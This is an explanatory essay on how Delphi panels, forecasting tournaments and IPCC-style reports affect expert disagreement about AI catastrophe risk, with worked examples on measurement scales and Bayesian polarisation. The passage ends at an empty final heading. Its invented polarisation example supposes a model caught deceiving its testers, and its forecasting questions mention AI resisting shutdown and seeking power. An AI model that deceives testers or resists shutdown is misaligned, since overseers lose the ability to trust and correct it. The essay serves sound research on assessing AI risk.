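# Do formal assessment processes narrow expert disagreement about AI risk or harden it?

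## How expert disagreement is measured, and what can move it

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) can differ by a factor of a hundred or more in their estimates of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Several organisations have put such experts through formal processes, including anonymous panels, forecasting contests, moderated debates and jointly written reports. Some were meant to assess the risk and others to reduce the disagreement. These processes may bring opposing estimates closer together, leave them unchanged or push them further apart.

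Ministers, insurers and journalists cannot check arguments about AI systems that nobody has built yet, so they rely on what experts publish together. A report signed by a hundred experts is worth a good deal to them if the experts argued and came to share a view, but less if they only looked for wording that everyone could accept.

The processes differ in how much contact they allow between participants. In an expert elicitation, interviewers follow a set procedure to ask each expert separately for probabilities or ranges. Members of a Delphi panel answer anonymously in rounds, see a summary of the group's answers after each round, and may revise their own. In a forecasting tournament, entrants put probabilities on defined events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The entrants may be domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of the subject, or superforecasters, generalists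 with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together under agreed rules to find out what would change their minds. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes the laboratory version, in which opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests. Scientific assessments usually end in a consensus text, a report whose wording its authors, and sometimes governments, have agreed to.

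Disagreement narrows when the gap between experts' stated beliefs is smaller after a process than before it. It hardens when the gap grows, or when the sides become surer of their views and less willing to change them, which can happen even if their stated beliefs stay the same.

### Measuring a gap

Measuring disagreement requires both sides to answer the same question. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, brought together 11 AI sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the two groups differed more than a hundredfold on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. When they were asked instead about the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity, the median sceptic answered 1% and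 the median concerned participant 32%. The less strict definition reduced the gap to about thirtyfold without anyone changing their opinion.

Disagreement can also be measured within groups or between them. The spread within a group is the distance among its members, and the gap between groups is the distance between their typical members, usually the medians. The spread can change without the gap changing, and vice versa. If ten concerned experts who ranged from 5% to 50% all settle near their median of 20%, and ten sceptics all settle near their median of 0.5%, each group becomes more uniform but the gap stays the same. The spread can also be larger than the gap. The concerned participants of 2023 began with estimates from 4% to 65%, a range of 61 percentage points, when the two groups' medians were only about 25 points apart.

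Measuring disagreement also requires choosing a scale. Suppose two people start at 10% and 1% and, after a month of argument, end at 8% and 2%. The obvious measure is the difference in percentage points. Another is the difference in log-odds. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so 10% is 1 to 9 and 1% is 1 to 99, and the log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds. Rosenberg and colleagues used a third, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is roughly the penalty a person would expect, under a logarithmic scoring rule, for forecasting with the other person's probability instead of their own. The table gives all three measures for this invented pair, with KL divergence calculated from the more worried person's side, and for an alternative ending in which both people become less worried.

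| Measure of the gap | Start: 10% and 1% | Ending A: 8% and 2% | Ending B: 5% and 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 9 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Log-odds | 2.40 | 1.45 | 3.04 |
| KL divergence | 0.144 | 0.053 | 0.103 |

In ending A every measure shows narrowing, by a third in percentage points and by about 40% in log-odds. Who moved more depends on the scale. The worried person moved twice as far as the sceptic in percentage points, but the sceptic accounted for about three quarters of the movement in log-odds, because doubling a small probability is a large step on that scale. In ending B the gap nearly halves in percentage points but grows by a quarter in log-odds, so the same result counts as narrowing on one scale and hardening on the other.

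Percentage points suit a reader who is weighing expected harm, while log-odds suit one who wants to know whether the arguments persuaded anybody. Several psychological studies suggest that people perceive uncertainty roughly on a log-odds scale. A sceptic whose estimate is near zero cannot expect it to move much in percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone at 0.1% who reasons consistently can give at most a 10% chance to ending up above 1%, because today's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later.

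### Agreement on what?

Experts can agree on a statement, on a probability, or on what the other side thinks. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% can both sign the sentence "advanced AI could cause severe harm". Agreement on a probability is stronger, though two people may arrive at 5% for incompatible reasons. Experts can also understand each other's views without resolving their disagreement. Participants in the 2023 study could summarise their opponents' best arguments in a form that mostly matched what the opponents wrote themselves, but they still disagreed. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a panel can converge on a wrong number. Nobody will be able to score a forecast about the year 2100 in time for the result to be useful.

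The kind of premise in dispute also affects what an assessment process can resolve. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorted the speakers' differences into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises, and traced the dispute over existential risk mainly to causal ones. A joint report can settle definitions and collect facts more easily than it can resolve a dispute about cause and effect in a situation that has not arisen yet.

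### Why disagreement should vanish, in theory

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same priors cannot hold different estimates of an event's probability if those estimates are common knowledge between them. A prior is the probability a person assigns before seeing any evidence. The estimates are common knowledge when each person knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. The theorem does not require the two to show each other any evidence.

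For example, two reviewers both start with a 10% probability that AI is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9, and each privately runs an independent test. One gets a result that is three times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not, which raises the odds to 1 to 3, or 25%. The other gets a result that is a third as likely if AI is dangerous, which lowers the odds to 1 to 27, or about 3.6%. They then tell each other only these percentages. Since each knows where the other started, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was and multiply it in, and both return to 10%. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage that Econlib (2015) quotes, describe another person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

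Real experts violate the assumptions, most clearly that of a common prior. The sceptics of 2023 tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones extinct. Both groups had the same evidence.

Experts' estimates are not common knowledge, because many experts never state a number and surveys often publish medians without names. Each expert must also believe that the other reasons soundly, or they have no reason to treat the other's estimate as a summary of evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how they would respond if at least three of five named alignment researchers (people who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) halved their own estimates of the risk. All eight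 concerned participants who answered said they would become less worried, while most of the sceptics said their views would not change.

A Delphi panel brings participants closer to common knowledge of one another's estimates, and an adversarial collaboration also pools their reasons. Neither procedure gives participants a common prior, which Aumann's theorem requires, so the theorem does not guarantee that either will resolve a disagreement.

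### How the same evidence can drive people apart

The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that even a lot of shared evidence does not necessarily bring opinions closer together, in a passage of *Probability Theory* (2003) reproduced in the blog post *converging and diverging views* (2009). He observed that people usually receive someone's claim that a fact is true, rather than the fact itself. A listener who thinks the speaker is more likely to be deceiving them than the claim is to be true may end up believing the claim less.

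*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) identifies when people who follow probability theory exactly can move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. A person's new odds on a hypothesis are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Two people who agree on this ratio must therefore move in the same direction, wherever they start. They can move in opposite directions only if they differ in some further belief about what the evidence means. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob see an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is ahead, but Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Smith is playing black. Alice therefore concludes that Smith is the stronger player, and Bob concludes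 that Jones is.

Now suppose that testers at an AI company catch a model deceiving them and correct it. One observer puts the chance that AI is dangerous, in the sense that it will cause a catastrophe, at 20%. Another puts it at 1%. Both know two accounts of why models deceive. On the first account deception is a symptom of a system with aims of its own. On the rival account it is a glitch, a common fault that ordinary testing finds, while a truly dangerous system would be too skilled for testers to catch. The observers even agree on how probable such an incident is in each case:

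| Account of deception | Chance of the incident if AI is dangerous | Chance of the incident if AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 60% | 15% |
| Glitch | 20% | 50% |

They differ only in how far they believe each account. The worried observer gives the symptom account 90%. Averaging the accounts with those weights gives the incident a probability of 56% if AI is dangerous and 18.5% if it is safe, so it is about three times as likely in the dangerous case. This raises the observer's probability that AI is dangerous from 20% to about 43% (odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4). The sceptic gives the symptom account only 10%, and the averages are 24% and 46.5%, so the incident is about half as likely if AI is dangerous. This lowers the sceptic's probability from 1% to about 0.5% (odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 198). Neither has made a mistake, but the gap between them has more than doubled in percentage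 points, from 19 to about 42, and has grown from 3.2 to 5.0 in log-odds.

Suppose research then settled which account is right. If deception is a symptom, both observers should multiply their original odds by four, giving 50% and 3.9%. If it is a glitch, both should multiply by 0.4, giving about 9% and 0.4%. Either way, the gap in log-odds returns to its original 3.2, because people who interpret evidence the same way shift by the same amount on that scale. In percentage points, the gap is 46 if deception is a symptom and 9 if it is a glitch. Agreeing on what the incident means therefore undoes the hardening but doesn't remove the disagreement the observers started with.

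A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the main question. It is convergent if its answer should, on average, bring two people's views closer together, and divergent if it should push them further apart.

In the structures that allow sound reasoners to diverge, Jern and colleagues found divergence in roughly 5% to 12% of trials when they filled in the probabilities at random. *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) proves that, in its own model, the chance that evidence will polarise two people is never above one half before the evidence arrives. Danenberg's *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) shows that public information can polarise sound reasoners on every issue at once, but cannot produce some stronger forms of polarisation among them, which go beyond beliefs on each issue taken separately. People's beliefs as a whole may also draw closer while their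 views on the proposition they care about move apart, as happens to the agents in a model by Freeborn that *Change My View?* (2026) summarises.

There is one thing the standard theory does not excuse. As *Rational Polarization* explains, it requires a person's present opinion to match their best estimate of their own future rational opinion, so nobody should be able to foresee which way a debate will push them. Two camps that could have predicted their own hardening are, on that theory, reasoning badly. (The paper itself rejects the standard assumptions and defends some predictable polarisation as rational.)

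Distrust can also keep experts divided. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) models scientists who discount evidence from colleagues whose views are far from their own. Opposing camps become permanent if trust falls fast enough as views diverge. They eventually merge if even the most distant colleagues keep a little influence, though so slowly that an observer might not notice.

The evidence from actual people is mixed. In a 1991 experiment by Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read identical descriptions of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained, and each side became surer of its view. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters saw a system that tolerates faults while opponents saw a fault that should never have occurred, but they claim only that the data cannot rule this explanation out.

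Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that participants pictured different things when they considered whether an AI would resist being shut down. Someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system defying governments, while someone who does not may imagine an incident that only technically meets the definition. Yet participants mostly agreed on the question closest to the invented case, which asked whether developers would try to disable an expensive system after it showed power-seeking behaviour. Of the 16 who answered, 12 said that a yes would make them more worried and only one said less worried. Participants disagreed far more about economic growth. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten said they would worry more about existential catastrophe, eight said they would worry less and four said their level of worry would not change. Members of both camps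 were split on this question. All these answers are participants' predictions of their own reactions, and their actual reactions may differ.

### What a fair test needs

To credit an assessment process with bringing a panel's members closer together, one first needs to measure their views before and after it, using the same wording about the same event. A report cannot show narrowing if its authors gave no numbers at the start, even if its text expresses agreement.

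A study also needs a comparison group of similar people who answer the same questions on the same dates without going through the process. Without one, researchers can't separate the effect of talking to opponents from the effect of thinking about the question twice.

When panellists drop out, it can look as though the panel has been persuaded to agree. If five panellists give estimates of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, and the last one leaves, the range shrinks from 59 points to 19 although nobody has changed their mind. For a fair comparison, researchers should include only people who answered both times, and report who left and what they believed.

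Regression to the mean is a subtler way that measured disagreement can narrow. An answer on a given day reflects a settled view plus some chance effect of mood or wording, so people selected for extreme answers will tend to give milder ones the next time. This is a concern wherever organisers recruit for disagreement. In 2023, organisers chose sceptics who had earlier put the risk of extinction below 1%, and looked for concerned participants whom they expected to be above 10%. They also collected a fresh forecast after recruitment, which removes much of the problem.

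Outside events are the hardest influence to rule out, because AI keeps changing while experts discuss it. The 2023 project ran in April and May, just after OpenAI released GPT-4 and as regulators were starting to respond. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three gave the policy response as their reason. A comparison group would have helped separate the effect of the news from the effect of the project, since its members would have read the same news.

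## Delphi panels, from the 1950s to AI

The Delphi method was developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked largely for the Air Force. RAND researchers had earlier looked for the best way to combine the forecasts of horse-racing handicappers, who were convenient subjects because they published their opinions daily and their forecasts could be checked within 24 hours. Olaf Helmer, Nicholas Rescher, Norman Dalkey and others then looked for a way to combine expert judgement more generally. They wanted to avoid meetings, because people find it hard to drop a view they have argued for in front of their peers.

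The first Delphi experiment concerned nuclear war. RAND kept it secret for about a decade, until Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described it in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. Seven experts imagined themselves as Soviet planners and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. They answered five questionnaires without meeting. Between rounds, the researchers passed on considerations that panellists had raised and data they had requested. The estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs at first and from 167 to 360 at the end. A hundredfold disagreement, about as large as the one over AI catastrophe, shrank to roughly twofold. But Dalkey and Helmer had no comparison group, and nobody could check the answer.

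### How a panel works

The organisers first decide who counts as an expert. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 people about 24 AI risks. Each person needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The choice of experts can determine much of the result, because the median answer among people who work on AI harms probably differs from the start from that among, say, labour economists.

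The anonymous rounds then begin, and panellists usually give written reasons with their answers. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes a version with four questionnaires. The organisers invited anyone whose answer fell outside the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers, to defend or reconsider it. Someone with an unusual view therefore had extra work to do, and could avoid it by moving their answer into that range.

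A panel may stop after a fixed number of rounds, when answers no longer change, or when they are close enough together. One study of software developers, *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025), required an interquartile range of at most 1 and a standard deviation of at most 1.5. Organisers need to fix the rule in advance, or they can stop at whichever round shows the most agreement.

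Suppose seven panellists estimate the chance that AI will kill more than a million people within five years. The organisers have decided to stop when the interquartile range is narrower than 10 percentage points.

| Panellist | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| B | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| C | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| D | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| E | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| F | 20% | 15% | 10% |
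| G | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Interquartile range | 1% to 20% | 2% to 15% | 3% to 10% |

After the first round, A and G fall outside the interquartile range and have to explain their estimates. A then revises slightly, while G doesn't. By the third round the interquartile range has shrunk from 19 points to 7, so the panel stops, and the organisers report a median of 5% with an interquartile range of 3% to 10%. The full spread has hardly changed in percentage points (39.5 at the start, 38 at the end), but a reader of the summary would not know that anyone had said 40%.

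### Why the answers converge

Real panels usually behave like the invented one. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that in most of RAND's experiments a wide first-round spread narrowed in each later round. But in a few early applications the answers gathered around two separate values, as if the panel contained two schools of thought.

The panellists may have converged because they learned something from each other's reasons, or simply because they moved towards the number on the feedback sheet. The invented table is compatible with both explanations. If the true figure were 20%, F would have started with the right answer and ended at 10%, and readers could not tell from the table that this was a mistake.

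When questions have known answers, researchers can check whether a panel becomes more accurate as its answers converge. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, mostly used students and factual questions whose answers could be looked up in an almanac. The spread of answers narrowed over repeated rounds, and more often than not the median also moved closer to the truth. Thirty years later Rowe and Wright, in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, counted the published comparisons. Delphi groups beat the averaged answers of people working separately in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they won in five, lost in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, and they warned that the laboratory versions differ so much from the original idea that it is hard to generalise from them. Students recalling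 facts are also doing a very different task from specialists forecasting an event that has never happened.

The harshest criticism came from RAND itself. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with rigorous questionnaires and experiments. He also objected that organisers chose experts unsystematically, that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laymen's, and that the feedback swayed panellists towards the group's view. Helmer called the critique a "singularly vituperative attack", and the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to replies.

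Some evidence already supported Sackman, at least on group suggestion. In a 1971 study of goals for a school of education, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant falsely told the panel that an item it had rated below average had received a high rating. In the next round the panel rated the item above average. No panellist had offered a new argument for the item, so information can't explain the change.

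Woudenberg's *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991) reviewed the quantitative studies and came to a similar view. It found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements, or that panels reached consensus by spreading information. The data suggested that consensus came mainly from pressure to conform, transmitted through the statistical feedback. The finding on accuracy is hard to reconcile with Rowe and Wright's later count. The two reviews are easier to reconcile on the cause of convergence, because a panel's median can improve even when most of the movement comes from conformity, provided that those who refuse to move tend to know the answer.

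Some Delphi researchers include that condition in an explanation called the theory of errors. Under this theory, panellists who know less are also less sure, so they change their estimates while the better informed keep theirs, which moves the median towards the truth. A 2005 experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl gives the theory partial support. Forecasts became more accurate over the rounds, but the majority swayed the minority even when the majority was wrong, whether participants saw statistics or reasons.

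Sharing reasons still seems to make panels more accurate. In a 1974 experiment, Roger Best gave one group the median, the range and the members' reasons, and gave another only the median and range. The first group was significantly more accurate on one of two questions. Rowe and Wright found in 1996 that people who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw statistics or nothing, but that the changes they did make tended to be improvements. A panel that exchanges arguments may therefore converge less than one that exchanges medians and yet be more accurate, which makes a narrow final spread a poor measure of a panel's success.

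These tests can't be run on AI catastrophe because nobody knows the correct answers. If a sceptic raises an estimate from 1% to 2%, the organiser can't tell whether the sceptic has learned something or given in.

### Agreement on paper

Panels also produce agreement through their rules for counting it. Under a 70% threshold, a statement that 14 of 20 panellists accept counts as consensus, and the other six panellists' objections may not appear in the summary. If 12 of 18 accept a statement, it fails at 67%. If two objectors then leave, the same 12 panellists make up 75% of the panel, and the statement passes. Dissenters have some reason to leave if the organisers keep asking them to justify themselves.

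Rewording can have the same effect. For example, nine of 20 panellists might agree that AI will cause a catastrophe unless governments intervene. After reading the comments, the organisers change the statement to say that badly governed AI could contribute to serious harm, and 18 agree. Sometimes such a change clears up a misunderstanding, but sometimes the new statement is just weaker, and the panel agrees on the wording without agreeing on the risk. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) lists lost nuance and inconsistent definitions of consensus among the method's weaknesses, and notes that facilitators' framing influences the summaries panellists receive.

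In 1970 Murray Turoff proposed a variant, the policy Delphi, for questions that have no single correct answer. Its organisers recruit people with conflicting interests and try to bring out the full range of positions and the assumptions behind them. They regard a clear description of a disagreement as a successful result.

In 2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a policy Delphi on European AI regulation, published as *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). They invited 203 people, of whom 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 took part in both. The first questionnaire had 18 items and the second had 12. They called a result low, medium or high consensus if more than 60%, 70% or 80% of answers, respectively, fell into two neighbouring categories.

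By that standard, the panel agreed strongly that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up (81%) and that the EU should not keep relying on industry to regulate itself (80%). Only one or two respondents in each round came from industry. The panel did not agree on whether the EU should regulate computing power and chips directly. Asked whether safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on ever larger AI models in the next few years, 41% of respondents said this was unlikely and 41% were neutral. Strangely, the rule led Ojanen and colleagues to combine these answers and record a high consensus of "neutral to unlikely", at 82%.

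Ojanen and colleagues asked respondents to rate the risks that AI would pose to society over the next two decades. The ratings were similar, averaging 3.95 out of 5 with a standard deviation of only 0.65, but the written answers showed a division that the ratings did not capture, between people focused on near-term harms to society and people worried about existential safety. The second round had new items and seven new respondents and did not repeat the question, so the study cannot show whether anyone's view of the risk changed.

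### Panels on AI risk

Delphi panels are common in medicine, where a large international one addressed COVID-19, but still rare in research on severe AI risks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review by Alon and colleagues of 13 Delphi studies from 2014 to 2024 on the future of AI, with subjects such as health care, manufacturing and the development of general capabilities. To estimate when human-level AI will arrive, researchers have relied more on surveys, whose respondents usually don't see one another's answers.

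SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has run two small panels on hacking. Both used a modified Delphi called the IDEA protocol (for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which experts answer privately, discuss the results together and answer again. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), they don't have to reach consensus or even change their estimates. The organisers average the final estimates, however much they still differ. Because the experts talk to each other, they lose some of the anonymity that RAND thought essential.

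For the pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of a language model. The experts were told that the chance without a model was 25%, and that the model could solve hacking exercises up to a stated difficulty. For each of five exercises, they had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. Eleven of the 20 invited experts accepted, and seven answered every question. On average, they estimated that the models of the time raised the chance to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

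Murray and colleagues report a "large divergence in opinion" among the experts. They left out two people's answers after learning that both had misread the question. Leaving them out was reasonable, but the misreadings show how easily different interpretations of a question can look like different beliefs, even among people in the same online workshop.

The second panel, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), was slower and more thorough. Nine of the 43 experts whom SaferAI approached took part. Each considered a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller company, and gave up to 50 estimates with reasons and upper and lower bounds. Superforecasters then led a discussion, and the experts answered again. Their final estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, varied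 much more than their estimates of probabilities, and varied most for the most capable hypothetical AI systems. Murray and colleagues note that the scale may partly explain the greater variation in quantities, since a probability can't exceed 100% but the number of attackers has no such limit.

They also checked whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as people should if they treat their colleagues' disagreement as a reason for doubt. The correlation averaged 0.38, but for individual experts it ranged from almost zero (0.08) to 0.80. This is a problem for the theory of errors, because if some outliers are as confident as everyone else, researchers can't tell from their willingness to move how much they know.

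Saeri and colleagues ran the largest of these panels, in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 panellists, 214 completed all three rounds. Panellists rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. This threshold is far lower than the death of 10% of humanity, and the financial threshold is lower still.

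The panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carried on as before. For dangerous AI capabilities it was 21.5%, falling to 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. Saeri and colleagues did not test for consensus on these probabilities, only on ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. Consensus required at least 90% of answers on a five-point scale to fall within one point of the median and more than 60% to match it exactly (the supplement says more than 50%).

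Many of those ratings passed. Panellists mostly agreed that the developers of general-purpose AI carry a high responsibility, and that users and the public are highly exposed. They agreed much less about the middle of the scale. When the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of items met the test, compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of this is arithmetic. If the median is 5 out of 5, at least half of the answers must be 5, so the item has nearly passed the second condition before anyone checks. A median of 3 guarantees nothing of the kind. (The first condition works the other way, because 5 has only one neighbouring point.)

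Saeri and colleagues write that experts "diverge sharply" on catastrophe itself, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of the spread. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities is 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval measures uncertainty about the average, not the range of opinion, and it narrows as a panel grows. If all 120 people who claimed expertise on that risk answered, its width implies a standard deviation of roughly 27 percentage points. If only 80 did, the standard deviation is about 22. Both figures are larger than the average of 21.5%, so many panellists must have been close to zero while others were far above the average.

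The feedback on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, shows the reasons behind such numbers. In the third round, panellists could read an AI-written summary of their colleagues' comments on this risk. Some thought serious harm was unlikely but could become catastrophic very fast, and others thought the whole scenario implausible with current kinds of AI. Reading a colleague's comment won't settle this, because the two groups disagree about what sort of thing an AI system is. A panellist who believes that current systems have no goals of their own can read any number of warnings without changing the estimate. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the Delphi method exposes disagreements of this kind "rather than resolves" them, and suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve them.

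Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that panellists rated the areas likely to concern them most. Even if their answers had converged, the result would have shown agreement mainly among people who study AI risks, whereas the hundredfold gap is between such people and outside sceptics. About 190 people, many of them panellists, signed the paper despite differing widely on the probabilities in it.

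| Panel | Experts | Rounds | Test of consensus | Spread on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ojanen and colleagues, European AI policy | 22, then 19 (12 in both) | 2 | More than 60%, 70% or 80% in neighbouring categories | Risk question asked only once |
| Murray and colleagues, malware pilot | 7 answered everything | 2 | None | Large; no change between rounds among the findings |
| Murray and colleagues, ransomware | 9 | 2 | None | Large for quantities; no change between rounds among the findings |
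| Saeri and colleagues, 24 AI risks | 272, of whom 214 finished | 3 | 90% within one point and more than 60% on the median; not used for severity | Large; no change between rounds among the findings |

None of the four studies lists a change in spread between rounds among its findings. Saeri and colleagues have made the data from the largest panel public, so an analyst might be able to calculate the change for that panel. Without a comparison group, though, the analyst couldn't tell what caused even a clear narrowing.

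Some researchers have begun to replace the panellists with language models. Murray and colleagues had one model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes panels in which models fill every role, including that of the mediator who writes the feedback. In the ransomware study, the simulated experts' estimates were closer together than the human experts' were. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. Such panels are cheap to run and may forecast well, but their agreement is between copies of one model that learned from the same text, so it can't show whether human experts have come any closer to agreeing.

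## Climate assessments since 1979

The Delphi panels on AI are too recent to show how expert opinion changes over decades. Climate science has a longer record. Since 1979, scientists have repeatedly estimated how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. Most of these estimates come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up in 1988. The IPCC later inspired international panels on AI.

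### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC's members are governments, and its authors are scientists who assess published research. The authors work in three working groups, which cover the physical climate, the effects of climate change and ways of limiting it. Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2013), a scoping meeting drafts an outline, and governments decide whether to commission the report and what it should cover. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. The elected officers of each working group choose the teams, which should reflect the range of scientific views and include people from rich and poor countries.

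In their drafts, the authors have to identify competing views with significant scientific support and give the arguments for each. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. Each round normally lasts eight weeks. Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who play no part in writing it. According to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, their duties include ensuring that the text adequately reflects genuine controversies. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so readers can look up the objections that the authors rejected.

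Authors express uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. A separate scale of confidence, from very low to very high, depends on how strong the evidence is and how much the scientific literature agrees. An author who believes the probability is 70% and another who believes it is 95% can still both accept "likely".

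Governments "accept" the long chapters as comprehensive and balanced without debating each sentence, but they approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Lead authors advise on whether the summary still matches the chapters. If it doesn't, they may have to change the chapter, which the rules allow after acceptance to make the two consistent. *Politics of approval*, a study of these approval sessions, notes that delegates often receive the final draft only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens. The session is then their last chance to tone down a finding or give it more prominence.

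Line-by-line approval gets governments with conflicting interests to agree on a text. The procedures include no step where authors record their own estimates before they start or after they finish.

### Forty years of one number

The warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, once the climate has settled, is known as climate sensitivity. Sherwood and Forest (2023), in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, describe it with a simple equation:

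C × dT/dt = F − λT

Here T is the warming so far, and C is the heat capacity of the system, mostly the oceans. F is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap, and λ is the extra energy the planet loses for each degree it warms. When warming stops, dT/dt is zero and T equals F/λ. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.9 watts per square metre, so if λ is 1.3, the planet warms by 3°C.

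Most of the uncertainty concerns λ, which depends on how clouds and other parts of the climate respond to warming. The estimate falls from 3°C to 2.2°C if λ is 1.8, and rises to 4.9°C if λ is 0.8. Equal errors in λ therefore change the estimate by unequal amounts, which is one reason researchers have found high estimates harder to rule out than low ones. Knutti and Hegerl described progress on narrowing the range as "disturbingly little" after decades of work.

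| Assessment | Range for climate sensitivity | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Charney committee, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | None |
| IPCC, 1990, 1995 and 2001 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | None at first |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2 to 4.5°C | At least 66% |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | At least 66% |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4°C | At least 66% |

A committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney for the US National Academy of Sciences produced the first range for climate sensitivity, using two early climate models. The members looked for processes that the models left out and asked whether these would raise or lower the estimate. They kept the models' estimate and put a wide margin around it.

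In a 1998 paper, van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and Shackley argued that later authors kept this range for so long because it had become an anchor for the whole policy debate. Scientists kept the numbers while the science behind them changed, and different groups could use the same range to mean different things. According to Lahn's *Boundary Objects*, modellers first used climate sensitivity to compare their models, but it became shorthand for how much warming to expect once they had to explain their results to politicians. In 1995 Bert Bolin, then chair of the IPCC, presented the range to the first conference of the parties to the UN climate convention. By then, anyone who changed it would have had to explain the change to negotiators as well as to colleagues.

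Sherwood and Forest give a more procedural explanation. IPCC authors review the literature but can't do new research for a report, which limited their ability to combine results statistically. Estimates based on warming since the nineteenth century tended to be low, while those based on climate models and ancient climates tended to be high, so the authors repeated a range wide enough to accommodate them.

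The record fits the second explanation somewhat better, because the lower limit changed when the literature did. It rose to 2°C in 2007 and fell back in 2013, after several studies of recent warming had produced low estimates. But the upper limit stayed at 4.5°C for more than 40 years, so anchoring may still have played a part. In an explainer by Hausfather (2018), *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler also disputed the idea that the uncertainty had stayed the same. The Charney committee had offered its range as a judgement from two models, while by 2013 the same range had a stated probability and was based on several kinds of evidence.

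### What narrowed the range

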